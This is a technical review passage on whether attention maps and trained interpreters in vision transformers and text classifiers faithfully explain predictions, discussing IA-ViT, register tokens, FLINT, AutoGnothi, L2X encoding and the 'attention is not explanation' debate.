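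Inverted maps appeared anyway. Whether maps were aligned or inverted depended most on how much the object's pixel values varied compared with the noise. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the noise was stronger and inverted when it was weaker. When the two were about equal, most were unexplainable. In the settings with the clearest maps, aligned or inverted, almost all classifiers were close to 100% accurate. Models trained on pairs, as CLIP is, instead tended to be aligned when object and noise were about equally strong, and inverted when either was much stronger.

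These were only tendencies. The researchers trained each setting three times with different random starting points, and in one setting for paired data the three runs produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. We can therefore learn little about one trained model by checking another, even if both have the same design and training data.

### A toy transformer with three possible maps

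Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model can follow the best possible rule with any of the three kinds of map. Their toy image is a row of numbers in which one, at a random position, comes from the object and the others are noise. For each label, the best rule gives every position an evidence value Eₙ, which is larger when the number there fits an object of that label better than it fits noise. The label's score is the logarithm of the total evidence, v, plus a constant (left out below).

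Their transformer has one attention layer, which gives all tokens equal weight and adds αv to each of them, where α is a number fixed by the model's coefficients. The class token starts with no evidence, so it ends up as αv. Patch token n starts with Eₙ and ends up as Eₙ + αv. The head divides by α and takes the logarithm:

class token: log(αv / α) = log v

patch token n: log((Eₙ + αv) / α) = log(v + Eₙ / α)

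So α cancels out of the model's answer but not out of the patch scores. Suppose the evidence for "cow" is 8 at the object and 1 at each of two background patches, so v = 10.

| α | Class token's score | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.30 |

The theorem proves that, averaged over all images, the object scores higher than the background for every positive α and lower for every α of −1 or less. The difference approaches zero as the magnitude of α grows. Since the model's answers are identical in all these cases, a loss that depends only on the answers cannot favour one kind of map over another. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that this proves each kind is possible but does not predict which kind a real network will have.

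The attention weights in this model are equal whatever α is, so a map of them would be flat even though only one position holds any information about the label.

The inverted version still contains the object's location. With α = −1, the final tokens hold −2 for the object and −9 for each background patch. A head trained on patch tokens could easily separate them. The class token's head ranks them backwards because it was made for a different token.

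### What carries over to IA-ViT

In an ordinary classifier, the final patch tokens have no effect on the loss, so Schaffer and colleagues mostly decoded the layer before. IA-ViT trains a separate head on the patch tokens, and its copying loss adjusts the tokens to suit that head. Schaffer and colleagues' last-layer figure of 93.8% is for ViT-B/16 without this kind of training. IA-ViT's map also consists of attention weights rather than decoded scores. The 98.4% therefore does not measure the quality of IA-ViT's maps, and the 1.4% for DeiT-S/16 does not prove that an IA-ViT built on that model would fail.

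The study suggests that patch tokens are a reasonable place to look for the predictor's evidence in ViT-B/16, since the five versions without sharpness-aware training had an A between 88.0% and 98.8% in the last layer. This premise is much less safe for other backbones. If someone built IA-ViT on CLIP's image encoder, training would start from patch tokens that score higher in the background than on the object. The copying loss might not correct this, because it rewards the interpreter for matching the predictor's answer regardless of which part of the image it uses.

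Using patch tokens for the prediction doesn't guarantee alignment either. DINOv2's classification head takes the average of the patch tokens and the class token as input, yet A ranges from 41.1% to 97.9% across eight versions. The comparison with IA-ViT is imperfect because DINOv2's head was trained on top of a finished extractor, while IA-ViT trains all its parts together. Decoding IA-ViT's own patch tokens after training would test alignment directly.

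### Background tokens that store information about the whole image

Even when the object's patches score higher on average, a few background tokens can differ greatly from the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norms (lengths) of the final patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. Most were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens usually belonged to patches that looked like their neighbours, as in a plain background. The researchers trained linear classifiers on one token at a time to find out what the tokens contained.

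| What the classifier had to identify | High-norm token | Other patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 22.8% | 41.7% | – |
| ImageNet label | 69.0% | 65.8% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 79.1% | 17.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 85.2% | 10.8% | 91.5% |

A patch of empty sky does not show an aircraft's type, so its token must have received this information from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network recognises patches with little useful content, discards what they contain and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

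Among DINOv2 models, high-norm tokens appeared only in the three largest of six sizes, but they also appeared in a ViT-B-sized network trained on labels. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments and found such tokens in some other small models. In DeiT3-M, a single high-norm token gave the right ImageNet label 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.2% for other patch tokens. It was much worse for reconstructing the patch's own pixels, but almost as good for identifying the patch's position (7.1% against 7.5%). The loss of local information is therefore less clear in this model than in the largest DINOv2. IA-ViT's backbone is small, so it may or may not have high-norm tokens, and Qiang and colleagues do not report norms.

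Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced some of this information to the class token. In DINOv2-L/14, they tracked the background patches that receive more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any object patch. By layer 15, these patches were directing 40% of their attention to the class token. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. Blocking patches from attending to the class token reduced the average norm of these background patches by 76% and the class token's attention to them by about 60%.

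IA-ViT's interpreter could therefore match the predictor's answers by using a copy of the class token's information stored in a patch of sky, and its attention map would then highlight the sky.

### The effect on an attention map

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that the position of a bright spot in an attention map can mean little. In a CLIP-type model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer appeared to drive the formation of high-norm tokens. By editing the activity of such neurons, they moved the high norms to patches of their choice, even in the shape of a heart, and the class token's attention followed. The model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% when they moved the high norms to an extra token outside the picture, but dropped by about 20% when they set the neurons to zero instead.

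The network therefore depends on what these tokens do, but not on where they are in the image. An attention map with a bright spot in the sky may correctly show that the class token draws on the token there, and still mislead a reader who assumes the sky is the evidence.

If IA-ViT's extractor had high-norm tokens, two of the model's losses could push the interpreter towards them. The attention regulariser could pass on any unusually high attention that the class token gives them. The copying loss rewards attention to tokens from which the label can be predicted, and high-norm tokens are especially useful for that. The published example maps concentrate on the objects, which suggests that this was not a serious problem in those images.

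Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, give a reason to check more carefully whether patch tokens hold the evidence where it appears in the image. In a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. When they masked input patches starting with the most similar, accuracy did not fall even with more than half of the patches gone, so the model did not need the content of those patches. Masking the least similar patches first reduced accuracy sharply.

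The 42.7% and the 98.4% for patch decoding can both be right, because Shi and colleagues look at a single top patch while Schaffer and colleagues compare averages. If every object patch scores 4 and four background patches score 9, 1, 1 and 1, the object has the higher average (4 against 3) but the top patch is in the background. People tend to notice the brightest spot on an attention map, so the top patch may be the better guide to how a map will mislead them. The two studies also use different scores, similarity to the class token and the score for a label. This difference probably matters too, because Shi and colleagues found that background patches made up most of the high scores, not just the top one.

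To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues add register tokens, which belong to no part of the image and which the network discards at the end. Models they trained with registers had no high-norm patch tokens, smoother attention maps, and about the same or slightly higher accuracy. But registers do not ensure that the patch tokens are aligned. In Schaffer and colleagues' tests, A was higher with registers for the largest DINOv2 model (96.8% against 75.6%) but lower for DINOv2-L/14 (41.1% against 63.5%). In Shi and colleagues' test, registers left the share of top patches inside the box almost unchanged, at 41.5%.

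A cleaner map can also leave out more of the attention. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the map over the patches may be uninformative if the class token attends mainly to the registers. For example, if 90% of its attention went to the registers, the map would show only where the other 10% went.

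## Two other trained interpreters: FLINT and AutoGnothi

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) proposed training a predictor and an interpreter together three years before IA-ViT. The interpreter in its system, FLINT, reads the predictor's internal features, as IA-ViT's does, but Parekh et al. also measured how often the two models give the same answer, a figure that is missing for IA-ViT. AutoGnothi, described in *Gnothi Seauton*, leaves a trained predictor unchanged and trains an interpreter to estimate how the predictor's answer changes when parts of the image are hidden.

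### How FLINT forms an explanation

FLINT's predictor is an ordinary image classifier. The interpreter passes the outputs of one or two of the predictor's late hidden layers through a small network, which returns 24 to 36 numbers, depending on the dataset, that Parekh and colleagues call attributes. Each attribute is zero or positive and should measure how strongly the picture shows some pattern, such as a wheel or a long sleeve, though nobody chooses the patterns in advance. A linear classifier then computes the interpreter's label scores from the attributes alone.

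Suppose a drawing has three attributes with values of 3, 1 and 0 and coefficients for "dog" of 0.5, −1 and 4. Their contributions to the "dog" score are 1.5, −1 and 0. FLINT divides these by the largest absolute value to get relevance scores of 1, −0.67 and 0. IA-ViT's map shows only attention weights, whereas FLINT's relevance scores include everything in the interpreter's sum. However, they still describe the interpreter's "dog" score rather than the predictor's.

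An attribute has no fixed place in the picture, so a reader has to find out what it stands for. FLINT displays the three training images that activate the attribute most, then alters a faint copy of each image to activate the attribute more, which brings out the pattern. In a survey of 20 people, 77.5% of the responses to correct descriptions of these patterns agreed with them, and 83.7% of the responses to deliberately wrong descriptions disagreed. People can evidently recognise the patterns, but the survey did not test whether the predictor uses them.

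### What FLINT's losses reward

FLINT adds three losses to the predictor's ordinary classification loss, with adjustable weights β, γ and δ:

L = L_pred + β · L_of + γ · L_if + δ · L_cd

L_of, for fidelity to output, is the copying loss. With f(x) for the predictor's probabilities and g(x) for the interpreter's, Parekh and colleagues print it as

L_of = −Σ g(x) · log f(x)

IA-ViT's copying loss has the two models the other way round. Taken literally, the formula rewards the interpreter for giving the predictor's top label a probability of 1, whatever probabilities the predictor gives the other labels. If the predictor gives two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an interpreter that copies them exactly has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives the first label a probability of 1 has a loss of 0.36. Training can also lower this loss by making the predictor more confident, because it adjusts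 both models.

The loss L_if, for fidelity to input, is the squared difference between the original picture and the one a decoder rebuilds from the attributes. It pushes the attributes to describe the image, including details that the predictor may not use. For example, one attribute for line drawings seemed to signal to the decoder whether an animal's head was on the right.

The conciseness and diversity terms in L_cd both use entropy, as SAP-ViT's penalty does. FLINT minimises the entropy for each image, so that an explanation needs few attributes, and maximises the entropy of the average over a batch, so that different images use different attributes. A further penalty keeps the attribute values small.

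Introducing all the losses at once often made training fail. FLINT therefore starts with the classification and reconstruction losses, then adds the copying loss in the third pass through the data and L_cd in the fourth.

### How often FLINT's two models agree

Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and line drawings (QuickDraw), each with ten labels. They compared its output agreement with that of LIME and of VIBI, a trained explainer that treats the predictor as a black box. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

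| Dataset | Predictor's accuracy | Interpreter's accuracy | FLINT agreement | VIBI agreement | LIME agreement | Predictor's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 36% to 68% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% | 67.3% | 49% to 75% |
| CIFAR10 | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% | 65.5% | 31.5% | 59% to 80% |
| QuickDraw | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 38% to 69% |

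On CIFAR10, the two models agree on 93.2% of the pictures but can both be right on at most 84.0%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 9.2%. Since the predictor is wrong on 15.5%, the interpreter repeats at least 59% of its mistakes. If the interpreter made just as many mistakes, but they were unrelated to the predictor's and spread evenly over the wrong labels, it would repeat about 2% of the predictor's mistakes. The overlap in mistakes is much better evidence of copying than IA-ViT's accuracies, but it leaves open whether the interpreter learned the predictor's decisions or inherited them with the features.

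FLINT explains the predictor's answer only when the interpreter gives the same one. When the two disagree, Parekh and colleagues check whether the predictor's answer is among the interpreter's top few, because the attributes might then still help to explain it. On QuickDraw, the predictor's answer was among the interpreter's top two labels for 94.7% of the drawings and among its top three for 96.9%. For 141 of the 20,000 test drawings, the predictor was right but its answer was not in the interpreter's top three. The three "apples" in this group hardly looked like apples and, by a statistical measure, they differed from the apples in the training data. Parekh and colleagues concede that FLINT does not explain how the predictor recognises such drawings.

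They suggest using disagreement as a warning about the predictor's answer. Their figures support this. On QuickDraw, the predictor must be wrong in at least 48% of the cases where the two models disagree, compared with 14.3% of all drawings. But the warning comes without an explanation, and these are the cases where a user would most want one.

### Why late features make agreement easy

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with VIBI and LIME is unfair because those methods had no access to the predictor's hidden layers. They also measured how much the choice of layer matters by training FLINT on QuickDraw with an interpreter that read a single layer of the ResNet18 predictor.

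| Layer the interpreter reads | Predictor's accuracy | Output agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 9th convolutional layer | 85.2% | 78.0% |
| 13th convolutional layer | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 16th convolutional layer | 86.5% | 96.0% |

The predictor's accuracy hardly changes, but agreement rises by 18 points. By the late layers, the predictor has already largely separated the labels, so the interpreter only has to read off the result. In the extreme case, an interpreter that took the predictor's final label scores as input and returned them would agree with the predictor on every picture without explaining how it decides.

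Agreement stayed high without joint training, so joint training is not the main reason for it either. When Parekh and colleagues froze ordinary classifiers and trained only the interpreter, agreement was 98.6% on MNIST, 92.8% on FashionMNIST, 89.1% on CIFAR10 and 90.5% on QuickDraw.

They encountered something close to the extreme case. They worried that each attribute might belong to a single label, making the attributes a "reshuffled version" of the class scores, so that the explanation for "cat" would be that the cat attribute is active. This happened when they let the interpreter read the last block of the ResNet. Only one attribute was active for any image, and each attribute was active for only one label. A large weight on the copying loss had the same effect.

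The conciseness loss does not prevent this, because one active attribute per image is as concise as possible. The diversity loss helps only partly, since a batch with all ten labels would activate ten different attributes. The reconstruction loss works against it more directly, because a decoder cannot rebuild a particular drawing of a cat from the word "cat". Parekh and colleagues also read earlier layers and, for QuickDraw, reduced the weight on copying. So the settings that gave the highest agreement were also the most likely to produce empty explanations.

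IA-ViT's interpreter takes as input the patch tokens after the last shared layer. In an ordinary ViT-B/16, one such token is often enough to identify the object, so high agreement between IA-ViT's interpreter and predictor would not be surprising, whatever the attention map looked like. A simple control would be to train a linear classifier on the same features to copy the predictor, without attributes or an attention layer. If this classifier agreed with the predictor as often as the interpreter does, the interpreter's agreement would not be evidence that its attributes or attention layer explain the predictor's decisions.

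Parekh and colleagues say that complete faithfulness "cannot be guaranteed", because the predictor and interpreter differ in their last part. They suggest avoiding this problem by using the interpreter itself to make the decisions. By their figures, this would lower accuracy by 3.7 points on FashionMNIST and by at most 0.6 points on the other three datasets. The interpreter's linear step would then be part of the decision, much as in SAP-ViT, but the hidden layers that produce the attributes would remain unexplained.

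### Shapley values with two patches

AutoGnothi's interpreter estimates Shapley values, which were devised in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are patches and the winnings are the probability of a label. A patch's Shapley value is the change in that probability when the patch is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the patches.

Suppose a picture has two patches, a cow's head and grass. The probability of "cow" is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.30 with only the head visible, 0.60 with only the grass visible and 0.90 with both visible.

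| Order | Head adds | Grass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grass first | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The two values add up to 0.80, which is the whole difference between the empty picture and the complete one. With d patches, the value of patch i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of patches that do not include i, v is the probability with only those patches visible, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. (*Gnothi Seauton* prints this formula with a multiplication by C instead of a division. The two versions agree for two patches but not for three or more.) A picture with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets, so nobody can compute the values exactly, and AutoGnothi trains a network to estimate them.

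### How AutoGnothi learns the values

AutoGnothi freezes the predictor, an already trained transformer, and adds a narrow side network that takes the output of every layer as input. In most of the image experiments, the side network's vectors have 96 numbers, an eighth of the main network's 768. Training has two stages.

The first stage produces a surrogate, a version of the classifier that can handle incomplete pictures. AutoGnothi hides a random number of patches by preventing the attention layers from using them, instead of blacking them out. It then trains the side network to give the same probabilities for the incomplete picture as the frozen predictor gives for the complete one.

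The second stage trains the explainer, another side network, which sees the complete picture and returns one number per patch for each label. For each training picture, AutoGnothi draws 16 random sets of visible patches. For each set, the explainer's numbers for the visible patches should add up to the change in the surrogate's probability from an empty picture, and the loss is the squared error. AutoGnothi also shifts all the numbers equally so that their total is correct for the complete picture.

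In the two-patch example, the targets are 0.20 for the head alone and 0.50 for the grass alone, but the two values must add up to 0.80. The best fit splits the missing 0.10 equally, giving 0.25 for the head and 0.55 for the grass, which are the exact Shapley values. The method therefore never needs the true Shapley values as training data.

*Gnothi Seauton* describes the result as theoretically guaranteed. With 196 patches, its theorem limits the average distance between the estimated and exact values to √(11.7 × e), where e is the amount by which the explainer's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If e were 0.001, the limit would be 0.108. But if the patches shared a total of 1 equally, the vector of 196 exact values would have a length of only 0.071, so the theorem allows a useless explanation even when the excess loss is small. Nobody knows e for a real explainer, because calculating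 the lowest possible loss would require the exact values. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn in *Selective Explanations* that trained explainers of this general kind can mislead on some inputs, and propose a method to detect those inputs and improve their explanations.

### Results and costs

*Gnothi Seauton* scored the explanations on 1,000 pictures from ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. The predictor was a ViT-Base. ViT-Shapley, an earlier method, trains a full-sized explainer for the same task. The gaps are calculated from the other two columns.

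| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.958 | 0.958 | −0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.941 | 0.917 | 0.024 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.081 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.963 | 0.852 | 0.111 |
| ViT-Shapley | 0.984 | 0.812 | 0.172 |
| AutoGnothi | 0.987 | 0.795 | 0.192 |

AutoGnothi has the best scores, but they are computed from the surrogate's probabilities instead of the frozen predictor's. The explainer learned to predict how a surrogate's output changes when patches are hidden, and the test measures nearly the same thing. This gives both trained explainers an advantage over the other methods.

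The efficiency gains are clearer. AutoGnothi's explainer has 2.4 million trainable coefficients, against 104.7 million for ViT-Shapley's, and needs 77% less memory in training. Producing an answer and its explanation takes 52.9 milliseconds instead of 94.9. The predictor's accuracy does not change because the predictor is frozen.

Two variants are relevant to FLINT and IA-ViT. One trained the classifier and the explainer jointly in the same transformer. The classifier's accuracy fell by 4.0%, and the insertion and deletion scores worsened by 0.041 and 0.142. *Gnothi Seauton* adds that after such training nobody can be sure the explanation is still about the original model. FLINT's joint training did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the same doubt applies to it.

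The other variant kept the transformer frozen and trained only an explanation head on its final features. Its insertion score was worse by 0.038 and its deletion score by 0.141. Late features make it easy to copy an answer, but in this experiment they were not enough to estimate accurately which patches the answer depended on.

### What the surrogate can hide

FLINT and IA-ViT train on the predictor's outputs for complete pictures. AutoGnothi's target seems better suited to explanation, because it concerns what happens when evidence is missing. But AutoGnothi trains on the surrogate's outputs for pictures with hidden patches, never the frozen predictor's, and the surrogate is itself trained on the predictor's outputs for complete pictures.

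The collection of cows in meadows and camels in deserts shows the difficulty. Model B predicts "cow" whenever a picture contains grass, regardless of the animal. When the surrogate is given only a cow's head, its training target is B's prediction for the complete picture, which is always "cow" because every cow stands on grass. An ideal surrogate therefore predicts "cow" from the head alone. With equal numbers of cows and camels, it gives "cow" a probability of 0.5 for an empty picture and 1 when either the head or the grass is visible, so the head and the grass each have a Shapley value of 0.25. The values would be the same for model A, which does not use the grass.

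If B itself received the picture with the grass hidden, it would answer "not cow", and the grass would get all the credit. AutoGnothi's surrogate has access to the frozen predictor's features, so it may keep some of the predictor's own habits, but its loss doesn't reward that. A surrogate avoids the erratic answers that a classifier may give to unfamiliar, incomplete pictures, but it describes what the visible patches reveal about the predictor's answer, which can differ from what the predictor used. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) still uses this approach, describing a trained Shapley explainer for models that answer questions about pictures.

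### Explanations that encode the answer

A trained explainer can also identify the object on its own and encode the answer in its explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first, a selector, receives the whole picture and chooses a few pixels, which serve as the explanation. The second receives only those pixels and predicts the label.

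On handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues limited the selector to a single pixel, and the second network still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel cannot show a digit's shape. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the class in the pixel's position, so that one position might mean "3" and another "7".

To detect such codes, they built EVAL-X, a separate classifier that learns to name digits from pictures with randomly hidden pixels. It never trains with the selector, so it cannot learn the code. Given only the one pixel L2X chose from each picture, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about chance for ten digits. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose second network trains only on random selections. REAL-X's own accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% with the pixels REAL-X chose, although REAL-X could choose more than one per picture.

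In a subtler form of encoding, the selector leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. In artificial data with 11 features, the sign of the last feature determined which of the others set the label. L2X included this last feature in only 24% to 62% of its explanations, because the second network could infer its sign from which other features the selector had chosen. REAL-X always included it. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) calls encoded predictions very common in joint training of this type.

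Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of encoding based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the answer if the choice of features gives information about the label beyond what their values give. In the digit example, almost all the information about the label comes from the pixel's position rather than its brightness.

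FLINT's label-specific attributes are the same kind of failure. IA-ViT's interpreter could also encode the class in where it attends, for example by attending to the top left patch for every dog and the bottom right patch for every cat. Its classification head could then tell the two apart from the position information in the tokens. The attention regulariser discourages such unusual maps, and IA-ViT's positive insertion-deletion gaps on photographs suggest that its maps were not just a code for the class, but no experiment has tested this directly.

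AutoGnothi is better protected because its surrogate learns from random masks and finishes training before the explainer starts, so the two cannot jointly learn a code. A milder problem remains because the explainer produces a separate map for each label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that such maps can make the chosen label look more likely than it is by ranking evidence against it last. In the paper's example, a hospital note contains the words "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" may make the patient's chance of readmission appear to be 80% instead of 55%. In tests on three medical datasets, many such methods, when explaining the true label, chose features that predicted it better than the full input did.

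### A control for encoded answers

Comparing the interpreter's and predictor's answers on damaged pictures would not be enough to expose a code. If both use the same late features, hiding a patch changes those features for both, and the interpreter can still copy the predictor's answer while its map highlights irrelevant patches. The map needs a separate test in the original picture, before any layer has mixed the patches.

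One could test IA-ViT's map by giving only its highest-ranked patches to an evaluator like EVAL-X, which is trained to recover the predictor's answers from randomly masked pictures. If the interpreter reproduces the answer easily but the evaluator cannot recover it from those patches, the map probably encodes the answer instead of highlighting the evidence for it.

Passing this test would not prove that an interpreter shows how a predictor decides. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately encoded a classifier's verdicts on film reviews. Their program used only the verdict, with no information about how the classifier reached it, to pick the words in each review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. With ten words, EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7%, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on complete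 reviews to pass the test. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%.

A second comparison could use the same evaluator to score, for each picture, a map from a separately trained network that gives the same answer. If that map scored equally well, the result would show only that both maps mark typical evidence for the label. One would still have to hide the marked patches and run the predictor again to find out whether it used that evidence.

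## Different attention weights, same prediction: the dispute in text classification

Attention weights can mislead even when they belong to the model that makes the prediction. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly over text classifiers with a single attention layer. These classifiers are the closest precedent for IA-ViT's interpreter, which also takes weighted averages of vectors that earlier layers have mixed. They are an easier case because their attention layer helps compute the prediction.

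### Two expectations that attention did not meet

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested classifiers built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector, called a hidden state, at each word. Their LSTMs read each text in both directions, so the hidden state for any word could hold information from the whole text. An attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and a final layer computed the answer from the weighted average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes.

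Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

To test the first expectation, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup messages about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1 with both.

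Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, and the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. Part of this rise came from holding the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, because a word's gradient in the simpler network then contains its attention weight as a factor. But leave-one-out scores, which don't have this problem, also agreed much better with the simpler network's weights. The mixing of words in the hidden states therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between attention weights and these measures, just as token mixing does in vision transformers.

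The strength of the correlation also depends on the measure. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including the many words with almost no weight, whose order is mostly noise. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) instead used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the few large values. They found a correlation of 0.80 between weights and gradients for an LSTM with attention on IMDb. Jain and Wallace had considered the objection about noise, and replied that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was clearly higher. Still, people who read an attention map look mostly at the words with the most weight, so the Pearson figure may be more relevant to them.

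To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states fixed. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", yet the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

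Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that gave the same prediction for many texts in every collection. The main exception was the summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction. They suspect that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction changes sharply if the attention layer gives those words little weight.

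### How the weights can change without changing the answer

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that the final layer is linear, so the classifier's score is the weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get alone:

score = Σₜ αₜ (w · hₜ + b)

Here αₜ is the attention weight of word t, hₜ is its hidden state, and w and b are the final layer's coefficients. If the hidden states all get similar scores, the weighted average of those scores is about the same whatever the attention weights are.

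Suppose a review consists of the words "a dull film", and a score above zero means the review is negative. In one model, information about "dull" has spread to all three hidden states, while in another it is only in the hidden state for "dull". The last two columns show the probability of "negative" when 80% of the attention is on "dull" and when 80% is on "a", with 10% on each of the other two words.

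| Hidden states | Score of "a" | Score of "dull" | Score of "film" | 80% on "dull" | 80% on "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| Separate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.622 |

Moving the attention hardly affects the first model but lowers the second model's probability from 0.982 to 0.622. Yet both models depend on "dull". If the review had said "a great film", all three of the first model's scores would have been different. So when a prediction stays the same after the weights change, the weights are a poor guide to which words mattered, and the emphasised word may still have mattered.

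Real LSTMs resemble the first model. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. This average is 1 if the hidden states all point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. The models also often attended to tokens that could hardly be evidence. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention.

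### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached this component and chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them. For an average IMDb review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights to keep one probability steady, so failure would be surprising.

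Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that several explanations of the same answer can be valid, so attention could be one of them. This is reasonable if an explanation only has to be plausible. The argument is weaker if it has to be faithful, because two explanations that emphasise different words can't both accurately rank what one prediction depended on. They concede that people looking for one true, faithful account should be cautious about attention.

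They proposed four tests of their own, using the LSTM classifiers and six of the datasets.

#### Flat weights

The simplest test is whether a model needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifiers with equal weights on every word and compared their F1 scores with those of the versions that learned their weights. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. On IMDb, it was 0.902 with learned weights and 0.879 with equal ones. On diabetes, where the difference was largest, it was 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal ones. On the two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from the later tests. They argue that if a model doesn't need attention, its attention can't explain much.

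But a model trained with flat weights is a different model, which may have learned to classify text without relying on attention. Tutek and Šnajder trained similar classifiers normally and changed the attention weights afterwards. The table compares the losses in F1 on a 100-point scale. The first column comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures, and the other two from Tutek and Šnajder's.

| Dataset | Trained with flat weights | Flattened after training | Shuffled after training |
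|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| IMDb | 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Anaemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 |

On 20 Newsgroups, a classifier can learn the task almost as well without attention, but one trained with attention loses 9.8 points when its attention weights are made uniform. An explanation concerns the model that someone trained, so dropping this dataset was hasty. The last column also qualifies Jain and Wallace's result. Shuffling the weights may barely change the output for many texts, but it changes enough answers to lower the score by 13.4 points on IMDb.

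#### Different random starts

Adversarial weights are surprising only if they differ from the original weights more than the weights of two ordinary models differ from each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting coefficients. The attention weights were similar across these models on SST but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. The adversarial weights for those patients are therefore less surprising, but the variation is also a reason to doubt the original weights as an explanation.

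#### An adversary trained as a whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a complete second model to copy the first model's outputs while attending to different words. Its loss for each text is

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the two models' output probabilities, KL measures how far their attention weights diverge, and λ sets how much that divergence counts. The adversary has to use one set of coefficients for all texts, which is much harder than choosing weights separately for each text.

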